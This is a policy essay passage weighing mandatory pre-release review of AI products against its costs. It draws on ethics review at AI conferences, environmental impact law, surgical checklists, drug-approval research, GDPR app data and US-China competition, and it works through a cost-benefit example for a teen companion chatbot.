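NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asked for something similar, but only after the research was finished. In 2020 it required authors to submit a statement of their work's possible effects on society, both good and bad. It also told them that a poor statement wouldn't by itself get a paper rejected, and that they could declare that purely theoretical work had no foreseeable consequences.

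Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, examined how specific and certain 300 NeurIPS broader impact statements were, and whether they discussed harms or benefits. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. Both studies examined finished text, which can't show whether writing it changed anyone's research. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

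Authors also write what they think the reader wants. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that funding bodies mostly ask applicants how their research will benefit the public, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

The evidence is better on what authors do after somebody objects. At ICLR, another large AI conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 2,498 flagged papers from 2022 to 2026. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and for 446 of those the researchers found a later public version to compare with the original.

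| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing that the researchers could see** | 217 | 49% |
| **Mainly the wording** | 153 | 34% |
| **Methods, procedures or both** | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, authors had removed people's identities from their data or added safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Reviewers at the next conference might never learn that anyone had objected.

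The 17% could understate what flags achieve, because it leaves out authors who abandoned a project over the criticism and accepted papers, whose authors had the best reason to make changes. It could also overstate the effect, since some authors would have improved their methods anyway. But these possibilities don't easily explain the 370 papers whose authors knew about a concern and left the research as it was.

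### A duty to consider, but not to choose well

Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before building, funding or approving them. The agency writes an environmental impact statement, which must cover the significant effects and the feasible alternatives. The agency may then approve even the most harmful option if it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm.

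The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service had written almost 150 pages comparing five options, from no resort to one with 16 lifts. It expected wood smoke from new houses nearby to pollute the valley and suggested that the county limit stoves and fireplaces, but nobody had promised to do that. A lower court wanted a complete plan for reducing the harm. The justices unanimously disagreed, because the National Environmental Policy Act exists to prevent "uninformed" decisions rather than "unwise" ones. The developers never built the resort, and abandoned it in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons, according to HistoryLink.

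Under this type of AI law, the start-up with the companion chatbot could write that its product might cause lonely teenagers to lose their friends, and launch it the next day.

Required reviews sometimes change decisions. In the late 1990s, people commenting on a draft environmental impact statement for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, pointed out that it neglected the risk of wildfire. By the Department of Energy's account, the laboratory then studied the risk and cleared trees near some of its buildings, and in May 2000 a huge fire reached the site. Some officials probably also drop their worst ideas early because they don't want to defend them in public. But nobody knows how often reviews change decisions, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without one.

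The main objection to the Act is that it causes delay. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal railway board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote more than 3,600 pages. It approved the line in December 2021, less than two years after receiving the application. Two years later a lower court cancelled the approval, ruling that the board had said too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. When the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2025, after nearly three and a half years of lawsuits, construction still hadn't begun.

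The Court wrote that rulings like the lower court's had led agencies that fear lawsuits to "take ever more time" and write ever longer statements. This is the judges' opinion rather than a measurement, but the White House's environmental council found that statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In 2023 Congress set a normal limit of two years and 150 pages.

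The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on what a statement should cover. Even if a statement is inadequate, judges needn't cancel the approval unless a better one might have led the agency to refuse. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the ruling clarified the old standard or replaced it. The ruling should shorten lawsuits, but an agency now risks less by writing a careless statement. An AI law could avoid some of this trade-off by letting outsiders challenge an assessment within a few weeks instead of several years.

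### One checklist, two results

Surgeons have a much more specific duty to stop and think. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming who the patient is before the first cut and counting the sponges before the patient leaves. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a test of it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists*, a review of the human side of the subject, reports these as reductions of 47% and 36%.

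Ontario made surgical checklists mandatory in 2010, and David Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals there in the three months before and after each hospital began using them. The study covered 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after, by far the largest sample among the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports as an 8.5% reduction. The drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Complications hardly changed.

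Several things may explain the difference:

- Haynes's hospitals had volunteered, and they had local leaders and a research team to help them introduce the checklist. Ontario's had an order to comply.
- Some of Haynes's hospitals were in poor countries and had more cheap mistakes to prevent. Their patients were on average twice as likely to die as Ontario's, even before the checklist.
- The first result rests on only about 56 deaths before and 32 after, so the true effect could be much smaller than 47%.
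- Neither study had a comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals may have affected the results.

Staff may also have ticked boxes for steps they had not carried out. In 2012 Shauna Levy and colleagues published observations of 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed perfect compliance with the part of the checklist that comes before the first cut, but the teams had carried out an average of four of that part's 13 steps, and no team had completed them all. Ethics staff at technology companies described the same gap between policy and practice, which is called decoupling.

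Training helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviewed 25 studies and found mixed results, even though the hospitals commonly trained their staff. The best evidence that the checklist can work is probably a 2015 Norwegian trial that introduced it to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

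A checklist suits dangers that people already understand. Surgeons, for example, know how to avoid leaving a sponge inside a patient. An AI company could likewise list tests for flattery or for answers about suicide. Such a list would be less useful for learning how a new product affects friendships, because nobody yet knows what to put on it.

### New York's missing audits

New York City was one of the first places to require an outside check on AI before use. Since July 2023, employers that use software to score or screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before they use it, and must publish a summary. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75.

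*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 audits in the first six months. Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits.

These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does that. An employer whose recruiters make the final decision can conclude that it is exempt. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion, because they don't know what software the employer uses.

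Employers also have reasons to keep quiet. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, while penalties for breaking the audit law start at $500, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes. The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

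Even an employer that obeys the law may not have to think very hard. It must publish the software's ratio but doesn't have to explain what it decided to do about it. It can keep using software with a very poor ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave open whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process, and how to interpret the evidence.

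### Waiting alone

Handgun waiting periods come closest to a test of delay alone. The buyer doesn't have to write anything or answer any questions during the wait, though the police may use the time for checks. In 2017 Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared American states as they adopted or dropped waiting periods from 1970 onwards. They estimated that a waiting period cut gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes an estimate that the reduction in gun suicides means 22 to 35 fewer deaths a year in the average state.

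Later estimates are much lower. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates the reduction at about 2% for gun suicides and 1% for gun homicides, and both results are consistent with no effect. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence as better for suicides than for homicides, and reports that waits of two to seven days seem to work best.

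Even the higher estimates would be weak evidence about AI companies. A short wait to buy a gun can save someone's life if the impulse to use it passes within days. A company's reasons for launching, such as pressure from investors, contracts and rivals, will usually remain a month later. A wait might prevent a panicky launch the day after a competitor's announcement, but a few days would be enough for that.

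### Reviewers hurry too

A government agency might take the time that companies won't, but its officials also have deadlines and holidays. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) studied several thousand drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia from 1980 onwards. Almost 19% came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea.

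None of these dates was an official deadline. The FDA, the US drug regulator, for example, counts approvals in years that end in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were trying to finish outstanding work.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The gap was larger in years when reviewers had left more of their approvals until December. Cohen and colleagues found that the result was not explained by how novel the drugs were, by companies timing their applications to arrive in the rush, or by the size of each drug's market in the United States. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. But reports are a rough measure of harm because doctors and patients report only some side effects, and the estimate leaves out any patients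 who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

The evidence on official deadlines is more disputed. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its target date were more likely to cause safety problems later. The FDA prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*, and Cohen and colleagues cite two papers that question how robust the finding is.

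FDA reviewers are experts with the power to refuse approval, yet they seem to hurry anyway. An official with 30 days to test an AI model could also rush as the deadline approached, especially if another model was about to arrive. Cohen and colleagues suggest a second look in January at drugs approved in the December rush, before those drugs go on sale. An AI law could also let reviewers stop the clock when a company's answers are incomplete.

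### When a requirement changes decisions

The requirements differ in when they apply, who reads the answer, and what a poor answer costs.

| Requirement | When it applies | Who reads the answer | Cost of a poor answer | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stanford's ethics review** | Before the research | Professors from several fields | No money until the review is complete | 4 of 16 interviewees named a concrete change |
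| **ICLR's ethics flags** | After the research | Usually one reviewer who objects and several who don't | Little, once the conference has rejected the paper | 17% of later versions had new methods or procedures |
| **US environmental statements** | Before approval | Other agencies, the public and judges | Possibly years in court | Unknown, though some projects changed |
| **Surgical checklists** | During each operation | The surgical team | A mistake the team could have prevented | From a large fall in deaths to no clear fall |
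| **New York's hiring audits** | Before use, then yearly | Anyone who finds them | Usually nothing | 18 audits from 391 employers |

Five cases are too few to show which column matters most. Stanford's review came early, had knowledgeable readers and held back money, and one of these might have contributed more to its results than the others. It also dealt with professors, who may be easier to persuade than companies.

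Still, timing probably matters. The Stanford grantee who had already collected the data could not act on the panel's advice, much like the product teams at technology companies that asked for an ethics review just before a launch.

A reader who understands the subject can notice what the writer missed, as the panel did in most of Stanford's small proposals and the commenters did at Los Alamos. Authors also find it easier to dismiss a reader who doesn't seem to understand their work. One author complained to Nishi and colleagues that reviewers had focused on a single aspect of the work "instead of seeing a larger picture".

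The power to refuse may matter less than it seems. Stanford's panel could only recommend that the funding programme reject a proposal, and it never did so in the first year. But it could hold up the money until researchers had answered its questions. Unlike with a fixed waiting period, applicants who think quickly and answer well lose little time. A company that ignored the questions would wait indefinitely, so the law would still need to give someone the power to block a release.

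A law could give an outside child psychologist two weeks to respond to the start-up's assessment of the companion chatbot, and bar the first trial until the team had answered her. The start-up would also have to complete a short checklist of known dangers, such as how the chatbot responds to talk of suicide. Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. A similar rule would make the start-up show the psychologist's objections to any later reviewer, so that it couldn't just look for a more agreeable one.

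## What delay costs and who bears it

Even during a two-week wait for the psychologist's reply, some teenagers would go without a chatbot they might have enjoyed, and the start-up would pay ten salaries with nothing to sell. A rule that held back every AI company could cause larger losses, including products that nobody builds and a smaller lead over China. Opponents of pre-release duties often complain that supporters leave these losses out. Economists have had much the same argument about medicines for fifty years.

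### The missing drugs

Until 1962 an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. Congress then removed the time limit and required proof that the drug worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model of the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted that without the new law the number would have stayed at about 41.

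Peltzman tested whether the missing drugs would have been useful, partly by looking at which drugs two states agreed to pay for. Illinois listed 31% of the drugs from before the law and 27% of those from after it, and California listed 43% and 29%. The experts who chose them apparently didn't think the newer drugs were any better on average. Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs, far more than they saved by not buying useless ones. He compared the overall effect to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

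By 1976 it took most of a decade to develop a drug, compared with a couple of years in the early 1960s, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Critics of the FDA called this slowdown the "drug lag".

Peltzman's argument is open to good objections. He judged drugs' value mostly by what people bought, but doctors can be wrong about a drug for years. One of his own tests also favored the law. The American Medical Association had rated 8 of 80 drugs from just before the law as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from after it. Drug research became less productive in Britain too, though less sharply, so the law probably wasn't the only cause of the American decline. His main calculation left out unusually harmful drugs, although he reported elsewhere that including them made the law look worse.

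Both sides can cite thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The FDA kept it off the American market, probably the most famous success of any pre-release review, but did so under the older law, which set a time limit on review.

More recent evidence supports Peltzman's point that delay can do great harm. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". It also points out that people who can't get an approved treatment often turn to unapproved ones, which may be worse. A teenager who can't use the start-up's chatbot might likewise turn to a general-purpose one that wasn't designed for her.

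Most of the costs Peltzman estimated came from drugs that companies never introduced. A four-week review of a finished AI product costs much less, provided it stays at four weeks and doesn't discourage people from building the product. Legislators who want a short review should therefore set the deadline in law and not extend it.

### A cancer tool and an entertainment chatbot

A regulator can err by approving a bad product or by refusing a good one. Drug trials usually allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it is meant to treat. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to calculate what that chance should be to do patients the least harm overall.

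For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. These patients have few alternatives, so trying a useless drug harms them much less than missing one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same title, put the best threshold for cirrhosis of the liver at 16.6%.

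The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose an AI tool is designed to find pancreatic cancer early in hospitals that have no specialist. If it works, it does 10 units of good, and if it doesn't, needless scans and biopsies do 2 units of harm. Releasing it is worthwhile if the chance that it works is above one in six. An entertainment chatbot might do 1 unit of good, because people have plenty of other entertainment, and 4 units of harm if it makes some users dependent. It should have at least an 80% chance of being safe before anyone releases it.

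So the medical tool, which sounds more dangerous, may deserve the quicker release. But that depends on what patients would have without it. If a hospital uses the tool to replace a good specialist, a bad tool could do 10 units of harm, and the chance that it works would have to exceed 50%. Current law often gets this backwards, with strict rules for medical devices and hardly any for chatbots.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also argue that a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than one for 10,000, because the result will affect more people. For AI, this is a better argument for testing on more people than for testing longer, because a month's delay also does more harm when more people are waiting.

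### Small companies pay more

Much of the cost of a review doesn't depend on the size of the company. Suppose an assessment costs $100,000 and a ten-person start-up spends $200,000 a month on salaries and rent. With a four-week wait, the review costs the start-up roughly $300,000 in total, or a tenth of its money if it has raised $3 million. OpenAI could easily afford the $100,000, and it has other products to sell while it waits.

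The best-known evidence that such costs drive out small companies comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared as the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, which suggests that the law kept out good apps as well as bad ones. The paper estimates that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

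Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the same time. Google had announced the removals in December 2017, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group, and these objections make it hard to believe that the GDPR caused close to a third of all apps to disappear.

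Their survey of 650 German developers is more convincing, although it measures something narrower. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the losses. Some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data that users would rather have kept private.

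Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small companies. The American state laws put most duties on companies with large revenues, and Europe's strictest rules cover only models that few start-ups could afford to train. These thresholds protect small competitors well, but they also exempt the companion chatbot however many lonely teenagers use it. For harm to users, a threshold based on the number of users would make more sense. The start-up might write a two-page assessment for a trial with 200 teenagers and need an outside reviewer only when it wanted to reach 100,000.

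### Do the leaders want to be regulated?

Large companies may want rules if those rules hurt small companies most. A $10 million licence would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could keep a dozen rivals out of the market. Mills notes that the leading companies need to stop customers from moving to downloadable models, which can be cheaper to run. They would therefore gain a lot from a rule that made such models hard to release.

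But large AI companies haven't consistently acted as if they wanted protection from smaller rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in September 2026 that it had also tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company that wanted to keep out small rivals should have welcomed those audits, unless it expected them to cost it more than they cost anyone else. Even Peltzman, who thought the 1962 drug law harmed patients, found it hard to explain the law as a way for drug companies to limit competition.

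Companies probably want some rules and fight others. Legislators therefore have reason to be suspicious of a licensing scheme that the leading companies helped to draft. But this is a poor reason to reject audits that those companies oppose, or rules that exempt their smaller rivals.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

The most influential objection in Washington is that American rules bind only Americans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this point on 8 September 2026, when he ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He argued that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter and there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

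The fuller argument is that the best AI will bring military and hacking advantages, and since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, even a short lead could grow until nobody can close it. A country that slows down to protect its chatbot users might then be unable to protect them at all, and it would also lose its influence over how others use AI. In June Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI only "because we are ahead", as quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The lead may be small. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% this spring.

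Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two months to a year. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never been less than four. In April, Bessent put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a downloadable model. The Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica then put the gap at two or three months, while an unnamed Anthropic executive had said six to 12 that same week, according to 凤凰网.

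The gap was much larger in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. In a joint test by the British and American governments, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

American chip controls may also be widening the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A US rule introduced in November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*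 (2026). But the controls give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, experts say in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

Chinese developers can partly make up for weak hardware through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) says this could undercut the chip controls. Distillation also weakens the case against review, because if Chinese companies learn from American models once those are on sale, delaying an American release by a month also delays some Chinese progress.

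How much of the lead a rule would cost depends on what the rule stops. Take a lead of seven months, or about 30 weeks:

| Rule | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| **Four-week review of each release, while development continues** | Each release comes four weeks later, so the lead in released models falls to 26 weeks and stays there |
| **Four-week stop to all development at each of four releases a year** | The lead shrinks by 16 weeks a year and is gone in about two years |
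| **One six-month halt to development** | The lead falls to four weeks |

These figures hold only if China keeps up its pace and a review doesn't slow the next model by taking up engineers' time or delaying income. If the lead is only four months, the six-month halt would put China ahead. Bessent's argument is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone, but weak against a few weeks of review before release, especially since the American government and the company can still use the model during the review. The government itself kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days in June.

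Americans would also not be the only ones waiting, because China's filing system already delays the release of most public chatbots, though it doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally. By November Bessent was expecting the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Apparently he doesn't think testing before release means losing the race.

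The argument about competition with China is very weak for the companion chatbot, because American security doesn't depend on how soon a fifteen-year-old can talk to it.

### Late arrivals in Europe

Europeans have already had to wait for several AI products:

| Product | United States | EU | Company's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google's Bard chatbot** | March 2023 | July 2023 | Talks with privacy regulators |
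| **Meta AI, an assistant** | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Dispute over training on users' posts |
| **Apple Intelligence on iPhones** | October 2024 | About April 2025 | Rules on opening its products to competitors |
| **Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images** | September 2024 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" regulation |

These delays came from data protection and competition law, and none of the companies blamed a duty to assess AI risks before release. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply at the time. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI still launched GPT-5 in Europe and America on the same day, five days later.

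Companies also have reason to exaggerate, because a missing feature annoys voters and a company can hope they will blame the law. Apple explained its delay in Europe by saying the EU's competition rules might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took the delay as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Both explanations could be partly true, since Apple offered the same features on European Macs, which those rules didn't cover.

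Some of the waiting was useful. In June 2023, Ireland's privacy regulator objected that Google hadn't shown it an assessment of Bard's risks to personal data, and Google gave users more information and control before the July launch.

Italy provides an accidental test of a four-week delay. Its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that get around blocks, so some of them probably never stopped using ChatGPT. When OpenAI restored access, it had added clearer privacy information, a way to opt out of training and a check on users' ages. The disruption was brief, at least for programmers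 in 2023, but a ban today would probably be more disruptive because people rely on AI for much more of their work.

### What the time can buy

A calculation of the benefits that a review delays should also include the harm it prevents and the time it gives other people to prepare. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that AI companies might have to slow down so that society could "harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

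Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in 1,000 widely used programs, and the programs' makers can fix half of those still vulnerable every two weeks. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can target all 1,000. If the makers get it four weeks earlier, 250 are still vulnerable when attackers get it. The delay helps only if the makers have the model during it, so a company should give it to them first rather than withhold it from everyone. People who never install updates will still be exposed.

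Delay can also protect public trust, which is harder to measure. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit that month, partly because the state believed the company had withheld video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had been expanding quickly, and its customers ended up waiting far longer for its cars than any review would have required. One case can't prove that slower companies keep the public's trust, but it does show that releasing a product quickly can delay its benefits.

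### Four weeks for the companion chatbot

Suppose one million teenagers would use the companion chatbot, and a week of it is worth $2 to each of them, roughly the price of a cheap subscription. A four-week delay would then cost them $8 million in benefits.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the chatbot has a serious fault, and that four weeks of outside review would have a 50% chance of finding it. If released, the fault would harm 1,000 teenagers a week, with the harm to each valued at $10,000. Over 26 weeks without anyone noticing, that adds up to $260 million. The review has a 5% chance of preventing this harm, so it saves $13 million on average, which is $5 million more than it costs.

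All these numbers are guesses, so it is worth changing them one at a time:

| Assumption | Low and high values | Net value of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit per user per week** | $4 to $1 | –$3 million to +$9 million |
| **Chance of a serious fault** | 5% to 20% | –$1.5 million to +$18 million |
| **Chance that the review finds it** | 25% to 75% | –$1.5 million to +$11.5 million |
| **Harm to each affected teenager** | $5,000 to $20,000 | –$1.5 million to +$18 million |
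| **Time before anyone notices the fault** | 1 week to 2 years | –$7.5 million to +$44 million |

The last assumption, how long the fault would go unnoticed, matters most. With the other numbers unchanged, the delay does more good than harm if that time is longer than 16 weeks. A wider range for the harm to each teenager could produce a similar spread in the results, but there is good evidence that the time to notice a fault varies this much. OpenAI's staff spotted the flattery in GPT-4o within three days, while a slow loss of friends might take years to show up in data.

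The $8 million estimate is probably too high, because many teenagers would use another chatbot in the meantime. If half the teenagers found one just as good, the delay would cost the public only $4 million, although the start-up would still lose all four weeks of income. A company's estimate of the cost of a delay therefore tends to overstate the cost to everyone else. The start-up would lose less if its rivals also had to wait for a review.

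The people who lose from the delay are also different from those who benefit. A million teenagers would each lose about $8 worth of enjoyment, and some lonely ones might lose much more. If the chatbot has the fault and the review catches it, 26,000 teenagers would each avoid $10,000 of harm without ever knowing it.
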